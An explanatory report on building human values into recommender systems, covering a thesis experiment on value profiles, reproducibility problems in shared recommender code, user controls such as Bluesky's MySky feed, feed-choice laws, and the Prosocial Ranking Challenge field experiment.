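NDCG@10 is NDCG for the first ten books. Adding the profile improved alignment in three of the four models and reduced accuracy in all of them, though hardly at all in BPRMF. The choice of model matters at least as much as the profile. SASRec with the profile is about as accurate as UserKNN without it, and better aligned.

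DeepFM's result is weak evidence about values because the model barely worked. Even without the profile, it recommended less than 1% of the catalogue and gave one children's novel, *Okay for Now*, to 16,018 of about 17,600 readers.

The gains in alignment are small. Ten values form 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, each pair that switches from disagreement to agreement adds 2/45, or 0.044, to tau. UserKNN's gain equals about 1.3 pairs out of 45, SASRec's about 0.9 and BPRMF's about 0.4. All three gains are statistically significant, but with this many readers even a tiny difference would be significant.

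The gains are also inconsistent from reader to reader. About 7.7% of readers became better aligned in all four models, and 4.7% worse aligned in all four. If a coin toss had decided each reader's result in each model, both figures would be about 6.3%.

None of the four models uses the books' content, so the experiment includes no content-based recommender. BPRMF is both a collaborative and a learning-to-rank recommender. The experiment therefore compares individual models rather than the three families.

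### Does the alignment score measure values?

Doting first checked whether the dictionary works on book reviews. If it measures lasting values, a reader's scores should be similar from year to year. On reviews of poetry, the correlation between years averaged only 0.08, compared with 0.32 in the study that introduced the dictionary. The correlation reached a level similar to the original study's only among readers with at least four reviews a year, the group Doting kept.

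The dictionary also put the wrong values opposite each other on Schwartz's circle. Self-transcendence was opposite openness to change instead of self-enhancement, and self-enhancement was opposite conservation. Doting concluded that the dictionary was usable, since the four groups were at least clearly separate. That seems generous, because which values conflict is central to the theory.

The dictionary's creators had found that its scores for security, conformity and power did not match questionnaire answers. In Doting's data, readers who scored high on power were more likely to lose alignment, perhaps because their scores were inaccurate.

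Another problem is that the same dictionary supplies the input and scores the outcome. People who review family sagas will write about families whatever their own values are, and so will the books' publishers. A reader's alignment score can therefore rise just because the model recommends more books on her usual subjects. This is less circular than training a system on the score it will be judged by, since Doting's models had no access to the books' value scores. But a questionnaire for readers, or human ratings of the books, would be a much better test.

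It is also unclear what level of alignment to expect by chance. Caring and independent thinking rank near the top, and tradition at the bottom, for both the average reader and the average list. Calculated from the averages that Doting reports, the tau between the average reader and the average UserKNN list is about 0.4, higher than the 0.269 between actual readers and their own lists. A reader might therefore match a stranger's list fairly well. The natural control is to shuffle the profiles among readers and measure alignment again, as the study of declared news interests did.

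### Longer training and more popular books

BPRMF's much larger apparent gain from the profile may be partly due to longer training. The software stops training when accuracy stops improving, which happened after 20 passes through the data without the profile and after 70 with it. With the profile, alignment rose from 0.269 to 0.352, or 31%, and the share of the catalogue that the model recommended to at least one reader rose from 6% to 27%.

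Doting noticed this and trained the ordinary model for 70 passes as well. Longer training alone raised alignment to 0.336, about four times as much as the profile then added, and coverage of the catalogue to 30%. Accuracy barely changed. After 20 passes the model was probably still recommending much the same bestsellers to everyone, so the first comparison measured personalisation in general. (The thesis also gives a confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.013 for that first gain of 0.083, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

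As an unwelcome side effect, the profile made three of the models recommend more popular books. In UserKNN, the average recommended book had 679 interactions in the training data, up from 350, and *The Fault in Our Stars* appeared in 3,466 lists, up from 670. The average popularity of SASRec's recommendations rose by 59% and BPRMF's by 7%. The share of the catalogue that SASRec recommended also fell, from 89% to 48%.

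Doting suggests that popular books are safe matches for many profiles. In UserKNN, the reason may be simpler. The model draws on a reader's ten nearest neighbours, and when values help to choose them, they have less reading in common with her. Ten loosely related readers are most likely to share a bestseller. Either way, a change meant to make recommendations more personal made people's lists more alike and gave most authors less exposure.

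### Data, training or output

All of Doting's changes happen inside the model. Evidence on whether a team would do better to change the data or the finished list comes mainly from research on fairness, where the broadest comparisons are of classifiers used for decisions such as who gets a loan.

Changes to training have an advantage in principle, because training can balance fairness against accuracy at every step, while a later correction has to work with the scores the model has already produced. But the results of comparisons aren't very stable. Narla describes a comparison by Friedler and colleagues (2019) whose results depended on how the data were split into training and test sets. A later comparison, by Chen and colleagues (2023), covered 17 methods but only five datasets, most of them the same few the field always uses. Another reason for caution, according to Ferrara (2026) in *Statistical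 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, is that standard fairness measures often flag gaps in small groups when those gaps are essentially noise, and miss significant gaps in larger groups.

Changes to the data can also seem more effective than they are. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that each group had the same success rate. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from audit studies still showed a gap of about 10%. As with Doting's dictionary, the fix and the check shared a source, so only outside data revealed the problem.

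Comparisons on recommenders are narrower. *A Data-Centric Multi-Objective Learning Framework for Responsible Recommendation Systems* (2023) tests MoRec, which changes how often the model sees each training example, against methods that balance several losses. MoRec's controller puts less emphasis on the other objectives when accuracy drops too far. MoRec lost less accuracy than the other methods for a given gain in revenue or fairness, and sometimes became slightly more accurate. But the researchers think the other methods did badly on fairness because their fairness loss wasn't designed for the measure used in the test, so changing the data may not be better in general.

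A team doesn't always have to choose one stage, since Mansoury and colleagues got their best results by combining percentile ratings with re-ranking.

The best stage also depends on where the problem comes from. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) recommends changing the data when the interaction logs cause the unfairness, for example because popular items dominate them. It suggests changing the output when the team can't alter candidate generation, but warns that this often treats only the symptom. Li and colleagues add that the effect of a change to training depends on the model's architecture, which fits the four different results in Doting's table.

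The practical limits of fairness methods, such as a re-ranker's dependence on the candidates it receives, also apply to other values. A ranking of the stages by how much accuracy they lose is much less likely to carry over. Unfairness often comes from distorted data, and correcting the distortion can make predictions more accurate, as it did in Yao and Huang's simulation. But if a reader clicks on articles she later regrets, her clicks aren't distorted data, so any method that steers her away from those articles will predict her clicks less accurately. Methods for personal values also need a reasonably accurate profile of each person, whereas fairness methods need only a group label.

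One comparison concerns a different value, the diversity of political views in news. Kompan, Havrila and colleagues (2026), in *D3.1 Validated Trustworthy RS methods for Multi-objective and multi-stakeholder setting*, built TUNNeR, which scores relevance and diversity in separate modules and adds the scores using adjustable weights. They compared it with SentiRec, which builds diversity of tone into training. TUNNeR was more accurate but scored slightly lower on political diversity (0.0834 against 0.0842, where 1 would be an even mix). With weights that favoured diversity, it narrowly beat SentiRec on both accuracy and political diversity.

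This suggests that adding scores together can work as well as changing the training, while being easier to adjust. But SentiRec wasn't designed for political diversity, and the margins are much smaller than the likely errors in the labels. GPT-4.1 labelled the news for political leaning, and on a separate set of 400 Reddit posts it agreed with the experts' label on 241.

### Errors in shared code

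Many systems are said to improve several objectives at once, and the HERMES team at KInIT re-tested one that had seemed to do so without losing accuracy. In *Choosing the Best of Both Worlds*, Stamenković, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2021) added reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to ordinary recommenders. They used separately weighted rewards for accuracy, diversity and novelty, and reported that the method beat the ordinary models on all three.

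Kompan and colleagues found a serious bug in the code. The accuracy reward should go only to the item that the person chose next, but the program gave it to every item, so the model couldn't learn from it which item was right. The test data also contained empty sequences, which added noise.

After fixing both problems, the team tried six combinations of weights. Increasing the weight on diversity didn't reliably produce more diverse lists, and the same was true of the other two objectives, so practitioners couldn't have used the weights to control each objective. The results depended instead on how strong the rewards were overall compared with the ordinary training loss.

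The original evaluation was also flawed because it measured each model at only one point in training, although different measures peak at different points. Kompan and colleagues instead considered every saved version with at least 95% of the best accuracy and picked the most diverse. Even the ordinary models then produced far more diverse lists, comparable to those of the complicated method. A team should therefore check the versions it has already trained before it adopts a new method.

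Other researchers had worked with this code without catching the errors. *Open Artifacts, Closed Research* (Gavornik, Marcincinova and Havrila, 2025) traces the problem through five linked publications, at least two of which were meant to check earlier results. The paper distinguishes reproducing a study, by running its code again, from replicating it, by rebuilding the method independently. Rerunning the code reproduces its bugs, and the matching results then look like confirmation. Sharing code still helps, since that is how the HERMES team found the error.

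Similar problems exist elsewhere in the field:

- Bekavac and Mayer cite a study in which simple methods beat 11 of the 12 neural recommenders that the researchers managed to reproduce.
- *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) tested five recent models that try to infer what a user is looking for, and at least one traditional model beat each of them. For two of the five, the published code and settings didn't give the published results.
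- *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) found papers whose models had access to test data during training, and code that didn't match the paper's description.

Correct code can also give different results. *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) showed that results change materially depending on which version of a standard method researchers install. Doting ran the ordinary UserKNN in a second software library and got an NDCG@10 of 0.0258 instead of 0.0177. The difference of 0.0081 equals the loss from adding the value profile.

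A reported loss of accuracy is only as reliable as the baseline it is measured against. If the baseline is undertrained, building in a human value can seem to barely reduce accuracy, or even to improve it.

### What a loss in accuracy means

Even a correctly measured loss in offline accuracy may not harm anyone. Offline accuracy measures how closely recommendations match people's past behavior, and a system built to change what people see will match that behavior less closely.

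The reading app shows the list C, E, B when the value weight is 0.6, while the click ranking is A, B, C.

| Articles that count as relevant | NDCG of A, B, C | NDCG of C, E, B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, which the reader clicked | 1 | 0.31 |
| C and E, which most readers found worth their time | 0.31 | 1 |

The same change appears as a 69% loss in one row and a threefold gain in the other. Dropping A was the purpose of the change if the reader regretted clicking on it. But if she was glad she clicked and finds E dull, the app has made her feed worse, no matter how good E's average survey answers are.

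Doting's results are harder to excuse this way, because a book counted as relevant only if the reader gave it four or five stars. When UserKNN stops recommending such a book, it leaves out one the reader liked.

We can't tell from the data whether she would have liked the replacement. Doting also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each list: 1 if the first book is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant book comes second, and so on down to 1/10. UserKNN averaged 0.024 without the profile and 0.015 with it. Any list with a relevant book scores at least 0.1, so at most 24% of the ordinary lists and 15% of the value-aware ones contained one. The other lists score 0, although most readers had probably never opened the books on them.

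### Telling a real loss from an intended change

Asking readers about the items that differ between the two lists would give the most direct evidence. The reading app could show A to some readers and E to others, then ask whether the article was worth their time. An average over whole lists would be less informative, because both lists include B and C.

A team that already has survey answers can calculate one NDCG for clicks that readers were glad of and another for clicks they regretted. If the value weight lowers only the NDCG for regretted clicks, the loss in accuracy is intended. If both fall equally, the system has probably become worse at predicting what people want.

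Old logs can help estimate how readers would respond to items that the previous system showed only occasionally. Suppose the app showed E on one visit in ten, at random, and the new ranking would always show it. We can estimate how readers would respond under the new ranking by counting each survey answer about E ten times. This method, called inverse propensity scoring, is right on average but noisy, because a few answers carry a lot of weight. Less noisy estimates exist, but they can be biased.

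Kompan and colleagues choose between such estimates by holding back part of the log and checking which estimate comes closest to the unbiased one on that part. Across nine real datasets, this worked better than earlier methods. But no calculation can help if the old system never showed E, which is a good reason to show a few random articles.

A live trial is even better, but Hidasi and Czapp point out that few researchers have access to a commercial recommender and that nobody else can repeat the experiment.

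Shuffling the profiles among readers would be an easy first test for Doting's models. If UserKNN still loses 46% of its accuracy when each reader gets another reader's profile, most of the loss comes from choosing neighbours with less reading in common. If the real profiles also raise alignment no more than the shuffled ones do, there is no evidence that readers' values contributed to the increase.

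## Making the values visible and adjustable

The value weight determines whether a reader sees article A or article E, but nothing on her screen shows that the weight exists. She might want to see which values affect her list, find out why a particular article is on it, or change the weight. A service can offer one of these without the others. X has published the weights in its formula, but users can't edit them. YouTube's "Not interested" button lets people influence their recommendations without revealing how YouTube ranks videos.

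### One article explained three ways

Suppose the reader asks why the app recommended E, the report on a food bank. The honest answer depends on the type of recommender.

| Family | Explanation of E | What she could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | "Readers who liked the same articles as you also liked this." | Whose likes count |
| Content-based | "This article scores 3 out of 6 for caring, and you gave caring a weight of 1." | Her weight on caring |
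| Learned ranker | "Of this article's score of 0.60, 0.12 comes from predicted clicks and 0.48 from survey answers." | The value weight, now 0.6 |

The collaborative explanation doesn't mention any values because the model's latent factors have no labels. The reader can't tell whether similar readers liked article E for its concern with poverty or because they live near the food bank. Adding value profiles to the model helps a little. In the earlier example, 0.38 of article C's score of 1.04 came from the reader's profile, and the app could show her that share. But that share reflects what people with similar profiles click, which may not be what they value.

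A popular feed on the social network Bluesky lets users see and adjust how collaborative filtering chooses their posts. According to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, the feed finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. Users can enter the address of any recommended post to see which of their own likes led to it. Pressing "show less like this" makes the feed give less weight to the people who liked that post. This control is easy to understand, but it expresses values imprecisely. Someone who rejects a cruel joke will also see fewer of the gardening posts that the same people liked. The feed also ignores blocks and mutes, so users who repeatedly block posts on a topic keep getting more of them.

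The content-based explanation names a value, and the reader can open E to judge whether the label is right, but the explanation can still mislead her about the ranking. E beat D, the profile of a charity's millionaire founder, by 3 points to 1, although D expresses more caring. Compared with D, E lost one point on caring and gained three from her weight of −0.5 on achievement. If she set caring to zero, hoping to see less like E, E would still rank above D. A better explanation would compare the two articles and show that E ranked higher because she had turned achievement down.

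The ranker's explanation gives the exact sum but leaves out how the model made its predictions. That matters little with two terms and a survey, but much more on X, where a large model produces 19 probabilities for each post. Publishing the weights doesn't make their effects easy to predict either. On the reading app, a value weight of 0.6 put E on the screen when the app used real survey answers, but not when it used a model's predictions that were all close to 0.5. A slider can also confuse the reader. At any setting below 0.46 she sees A, B and C, and only their order changes, so if she tries 0.2 and then 0.4 she may decide that the slider does nothing. A preview of the articles that would enter or leave the list would probably help her more than the number.

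### MySky

MySky is a feed on Bluesky that tries to offer all three. Bluesky runs on an open standard, the AT Protocol, which lets anyone publish a feed for others to use. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky as the work of Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley, who also co-wrote the list of values used in the earlier sections. *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) explains that they launched the feed as GreenEarth and renamed it because most people thought it was about climate change.

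Its settings panel follows the order of the pipeline. The first group of sliders sets where posts come from. In the makers' screenshot, 30% come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others, so the user has to set priorities. Another slider sets the maximum age of posts, from a few hours to a week.

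The second group sets the ranking. One model turns the user and each post into vectors and predicts how likely the user is to like, reply or follow. A separate classifier scores how constructive the post is, building on Google's Perspective tools for rating comments. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise this score, while generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. Engagement and constructiveness each have a weight of 0.5 by default, and politics has its own slider. The last stage penalises repeated authors and topics.

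Suppose one post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. If MySky adds the weighted scores, the default weights of 0.5 each give the first post 0.50 and the second 0.55. If a user raises the engagement weight to 0.6 and lowers the constructiveness weight to 0.4, the totals become 0.56 and 0.52, and the first post moves ahead. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where each post came from and how much each component contributed to its position.

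Users can change the weight given to constructiveness but not its definition. Tech and Social Cohesion says that anger can be constructive, yet moral outrage lowers a post's score, and a user who thinks outrage is the right response to an injustice can only reduce the weight of the whole score. This may change, since the next addition, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, is a language model that will score posts against a description the user has written.

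MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by the end of August 2026, according to Stray. That is a lot for a research project, and it shows that people will use a feed that isn't ranked on engagement alone. We can't infer that they want sliders, because users who never open the panel still get the half-and-half default. Running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, so the team lets other developers call its models over the internet. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray invites other platforms to copy the design.

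### Controls on the large platforms

The large platforms have also added controls, though these mostly concern topics. In 2025 TikTok announced sliders to adjust how often people see subjects such as sport, travel and nature, and it later added one for AI-generated videos. Pinterest announced a similar setting for AI-generated images in October 2025. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics Instagram infers a person likes in short videos and lets them add or remove some. Threads followed in early 2026 with "Dear Algo", which adjusts a user's feed for three days after they write a public post saying what they want more or less of.

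Instagram's list partly answers the first question, since people can see what the system has inferred about them, but it covers topics rather than values. Someone who asks for less politics loses the calm explanations along with the insults. None of these four settings lets a person keep a subject and change how the service ranks posts about it. In the slider experiment on X described earlier, some people used value controls to find topics, so there is demand for both kinds of control.

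Bluesky gives its users more choice over ranking. They can tune the Discover feed with "show more like this" and "show less like this", or remove it and make the chronological Following feed their main one (Suder, 2024, *A complete guide to Bluesky*). The company's announcements have often dealt with conversation rather than ranking. Its *Progress Update* (2025) describes lists that let people share their moderation preferences and a setting that restricts replies to followers.

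Users can also hand some choices to a group they trust. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, describes Bluesky's "labelers", filters that communities make and anyone can adopt. These suit people who know whose judgment they share but don't want to adjust 19 sliders. The same idea would work for ranking if a newspaper or a church published a set of value weights.

### Whether people use controls, and whether they work

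Mozilla ran the best-known test of such controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for the control group, no feedback. The researchers used a model trained on human judgments to count how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

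| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective option prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The policy is reasonable, but people who press "Not interested" may well expect the button to do more.

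A later experiment got a very different result for the same button. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. It had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

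The two findings are compatible, because the button can work for a determined user and still disappoint most people. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly and had no other habits, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as usual. If someone rejects one angry video and then watches three more, the system has more evidence that they want angry videos than that they don't.

Of the 300 American adults Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. About 83% of those who knew about it had used it to remove recommendations, or just under half of the whole sample. The button is in a small menu beside every recommended video, so controls on a separate settings page probably reach far fewer people.

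A company also can't judge from inside whether its controls are good enough. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of Chinese platforms that sell local services such as restaurant meals. The practitioners had taken steps to put values into practice, but users found these steps insufficient, for instance on privacy and trustworthiness. Thirty interviews can't show how common this gap is, but they are a good reason to test explanations on users before launch.

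### Controls or better defaults

If most people never touch a setting, the default matters more than the range of the slider. As an invented example, suppose the reading app has 100,000 readers and 5% of them would use a new slider, each gaining ten more worthwhile articles a month. The slider would add 50,000 articles, while a better default that gave the other 95% just one more each would add 95,000. To match that, the slider would have to help each user much more or attract many more users.

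Defaults still can't replace controls, because no single default can suit readers whose values conflict. Controls may also record what people want on reflection. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a party guest keeps eating the chips but would ask the host to move the bowl. Setting a slider once in a calm moment is something like making that request. Pressing a "more like this" button while scrolling is weaker evidence of considered preferences.

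Some settings shouldn't be left to each user, since they mainly protect someone else. A reader who turns down caring changes her own feed, but if she turns off a rule that guarantees small publishers some exposure, the publishers lose some of it. Suppose that rule gives them a fifth of the places in every list and that they would otherwise get none. If half of all readers switch it off, the small publishers' share falls to a tenth, even if none of those readers meant them any harm. Limits on dangerous medical claims also protect other people, since such claims can hurt people who never saw the post. The app could set a minimum for such values and let readers adjust only what lies above it.

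Companies can also use controls to shift responsibility. A platform that adds a switch can claim that people chose the feed they get, even if few have found the switch. The best arrangement is probably a default the service would be willing to defend in public, plus a few controls on the screen where the list appears. The service should publish how many people use each control. If hardly anyone uses them, it has to judge the feed by its default.

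### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their recommenders and give users some choice over them. Under Article 27, all but small platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach from the part of the screen where the list appears. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour.

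Article 27 helps people see which values shape their recommendations, but a general description in the terms and conditions doesn't explain why the reader saw E today. Article 27 also doesn't require smaller platforms to offer any choice, or guarantee that the description is informative. The reading app could accurately state, "We give 60% weight to whether readers found an article worth their time," even if the survey predictions had almost no effect on the ranking.

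The design of a switch also matters. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram made their non-profiled feeds hard to find and went back to the profiled ones when people reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to preserve it. Meta said it would appeal.

Australia legislated for a similar choice on 25 November 2026, when its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. Users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). They could make posts from accounts they follow what they see first each time they sign in, according to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026). Companies that break the law face fines of up to 5% of global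 revenue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The law should take effect at the end of 2027, but Anadolu Ajansı reports that the opposition has promised to try to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election.

Reports disagree about whether this makes algorithmic ranking opt-in or opt-out. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) called the September plan opt-in. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) described a pop-up that would offer people an opt-out, and added that most experts would have preferred opt-in. The distinction matters because few people change a default. A pop-up falls between the two because it reaches people who would never open the settings, though many will dismiss it without reading it.

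In the United States, a similar option for teenagers came out of a lawsuit. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay state attorneys general up to $17.1 billion over claims that it had harmed children. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta must let teenagers on Facebook and Instagram switch to a non-personalised, chronological feed. The California Attorney General's summary lists a night-time block that is on by default and that only a parent can lift, whereas the chronological feed is optional. Parents can make that feed their child's default, according to the privacy group EPIC.

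Critics quoted by Bansal and Hendrix object that this relies too much on parents and leaves the engagement ranking in place for everyone else. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the states may have to keep the reports confidential, so the public might never learn how many teenagers switched. TikTok made similar promises to Alabama a month later. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) considers TikTok's promises weak compared with Meta's. Keller also objects that private settlements give the affected users, including children, no real chance to challenge the terms.

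### Why a chronological feed adds no value

A chronological feed sorts posts by when they appeared. This removes predicted engagement from the ranking without adding any measure of the reader's values or well-being. If article A is newer than article E, A comes first, even though far fewer readers were glad to have read A than E.

Chronological order still favours whoever posts most often. If a reader follows a gossip site that posts ten times a day and a local paper that posts once, ten of every eleven posts come from the gossip site. DiResta and Kramer make the same complaint, and add that people have trouble discovering anyone outside their own network. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, chronological feeds showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they reduced uncivil content.

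Removing a bad objective can still be an improvement. On X, as described earlier, the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, but the posts that X amplified conflicted with them. A chronological feed of followed accounts would keep that match and remove the amplification. In a 2026 trial on Bluesky with 2,000 people, engagement-based feeds amplified more toxic and moralised content than chronological ones did, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. A third feed, redesigned by the researchers, reduced such content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much.

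Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies say engagement always falls when people switch to chronological order, even though users claim to prefer it. Lower engagement hurts the companies, but people who spend less time on a feed may be better off.

In Europe, at least, the law also allows more options than ranking by engagement or by time. Article 38 requires one version of the recommender to work without profiling, but it doesn't require that version to show posts in order of time. The reading app could probably comply by ranking articles on the share of all readers who found them worth their time, since that uses no data about the individual reader. Every reader would then see C, E and D.

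## Testing whether the change does what was intended

Showing every reader C, E and D doesn't prove that anyone is better off. The value signal may measure the wrong thing, the new ranking may hardly change what people see, or people may see different articles without being affected by them. Any effect may also fade. A team should check these possibilities in this order, because a later check is hard to interpret if an earlier one has failed.

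| Question | How to check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value signal valid? | People rate a sample of items without seeing the labels | The labels track something else, such as length |
| Did exposure change? | Logs of what appeared on people's screens | The new rule ran, but people saw much the same items |
| Did people change? | Randomised trial with surveys | The treated and control groups' answers change by the same amount |
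| Does the effect last? | A group that stays on the old ranking for a year or more | The difference between the groups shrinks to nothing |

### Checking the labels

A classifier can do well on a standard test and still measure the wrong thing. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a set of classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to find constructive posts. On test data, the nuance classifier had an 88% chance of scoring a nuanced comment above one without nuance, about the same as the classifiers for reasoning and curiosity. But when the researchers used it, it responded mostly to the length of a comment, and they dropped it. They also dropped the classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which flagged too many constructive comments.

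Suppose human raters find nuance in 80 of 100 long comments and 20 of 100 short ones. A program that judges by length alone, labeling every long comment "nuanced" and every short one "not nuanced", would be right about 160 of the 200, or 80%. An audit would expose this by comparing comments of similar length, since the program gives all of them the same label. The audit sample should also include many of the items that the new ranking moves furthest, because errors there most affect what people see.

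### Checking the screens

An exposure log should record what people scrolled past. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X that did this well. A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of the eight.

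*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint, reports that posts expressing such attitudes made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the change. The group whose extension moved these posts down then saw 91.2% fewer of them than its control group. A second group, whose extension added such posts, saw 23.1% more. Without these figures, a finding of no effect on people could mean either that the posts were harmless or that the extension didn't work.

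The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had several faults that exposure logs can reveal. For about two weeks, one ranker ran on x.com but not on the old twitter.com address. For another ranker, the software that labelled new posts failed from about 12 to 28 January 2025, so the ranker served posts more than three days old during most of the final survey.

A ranker can also change what people see by less than its design suggests. One ranker replaced 20% of the posts in people's feeds, but only on computers. For someone who does 40% of their social media reading on a computer, that would change about 8% of what they see.

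### Comparing people

A survey before and after a change isn't enough, because other things happen in between. During an election campaign, for example, hostility between parties may rise whatever the ranking does. Researchers therefore assign people to the new or old ranking at random and calculate

effect = (change in the treated group) − (change in the control group)

Suppose people initially rate their own party 40 points warmer than the other party on a 100-point scale. After three months, the gap is 41 points in the group that received the new ranking and 42.5 in the control group. The new ranking has made the gap 1.5 points smaller than it would otherwise have been, even though the gap grew in both groups.

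The groups' experiences should also be the same apart from the ranking. Re-ranking takes time, so the Challenge's software made everyone, including the control group, wait half a second. People who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any effect on their experience of X, and 74.2% said they had not.

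### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Challenge began as a competition in which researchers proposed new ranking algorithms and expert judges assessed them. The organisers chose three of the entries and added two rankers of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to test the five rankers on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 American adults. Each person got one of the rankers or was in a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

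The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. To measure it, the researchers combined the 100-point ratings with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. They measured experience by asking whether, on each platform, people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world.

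| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with traits such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and fearmongering | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
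| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

Only Add News and the ranker that also moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation significantly at the usual 5% threshold. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes significantly worsened people's experience.

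The researchers pooled results from the five rankers, as they had preregistered. Together, the rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, worsened reported experience by 0.038 and had no detectable effect on well-being. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Trust in other people rose slightly, while support for partisan violence and empathy for the other party didn't change significantly.

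Add News shows why a team should measure more than one outcome. Its designers wanted people to know more about the news. Users' scores on a quiz about recent headlines didn't improve, but Add News still had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and the worst on user experience. The researchers suggest that the experience may have been worse because news can be unpleasant to read, or because the added and replacement posts crowded out ones people valued, but they don't know the cause.

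### How far to trust the results

The effect on polarisation is small and uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.003 to 0.051 standard deviations based on its standard error. The researchers also describe it as a 1.5-point fall in the gap between the parties, equal to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. But the gap averaged about 40 points, and the 1.5-point change by itself isn't significant at the 5% threshold.

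The researchers registered ten main outcomes, so there is a good chance that one will look significant by luck. After a strict correction for ten tests, the worse experience would still be significant but the fall in polarisation would not, so the evidence for the side effect is stronger than the evidence for the benefit.

Pooling the five rankers' results shows whether experts can reduce polarisation by changing a feed, but a platform has to choose one ranker. The differences between the five are too uncertain to say which is best. The one that moved toxic posts down looks most promising because it reduced polarisation without a significant loss in experience. It uses classifiers from Google Jigsaw, which partly funded the two bridging rankers, so an independent replication would be useful. MySky's score for constructive posts builds on the same family of tools.

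The claim that less polarisation needn't reduce engagement deserves more scepticism. Even a change of 0.3 minutes is substantial when participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X on their computers, counting those who didn't use the platform. Time spent fell by roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by roughly 11% on X. Any of these changes would matter a great deal to a company that launches features for gains of half a percent.

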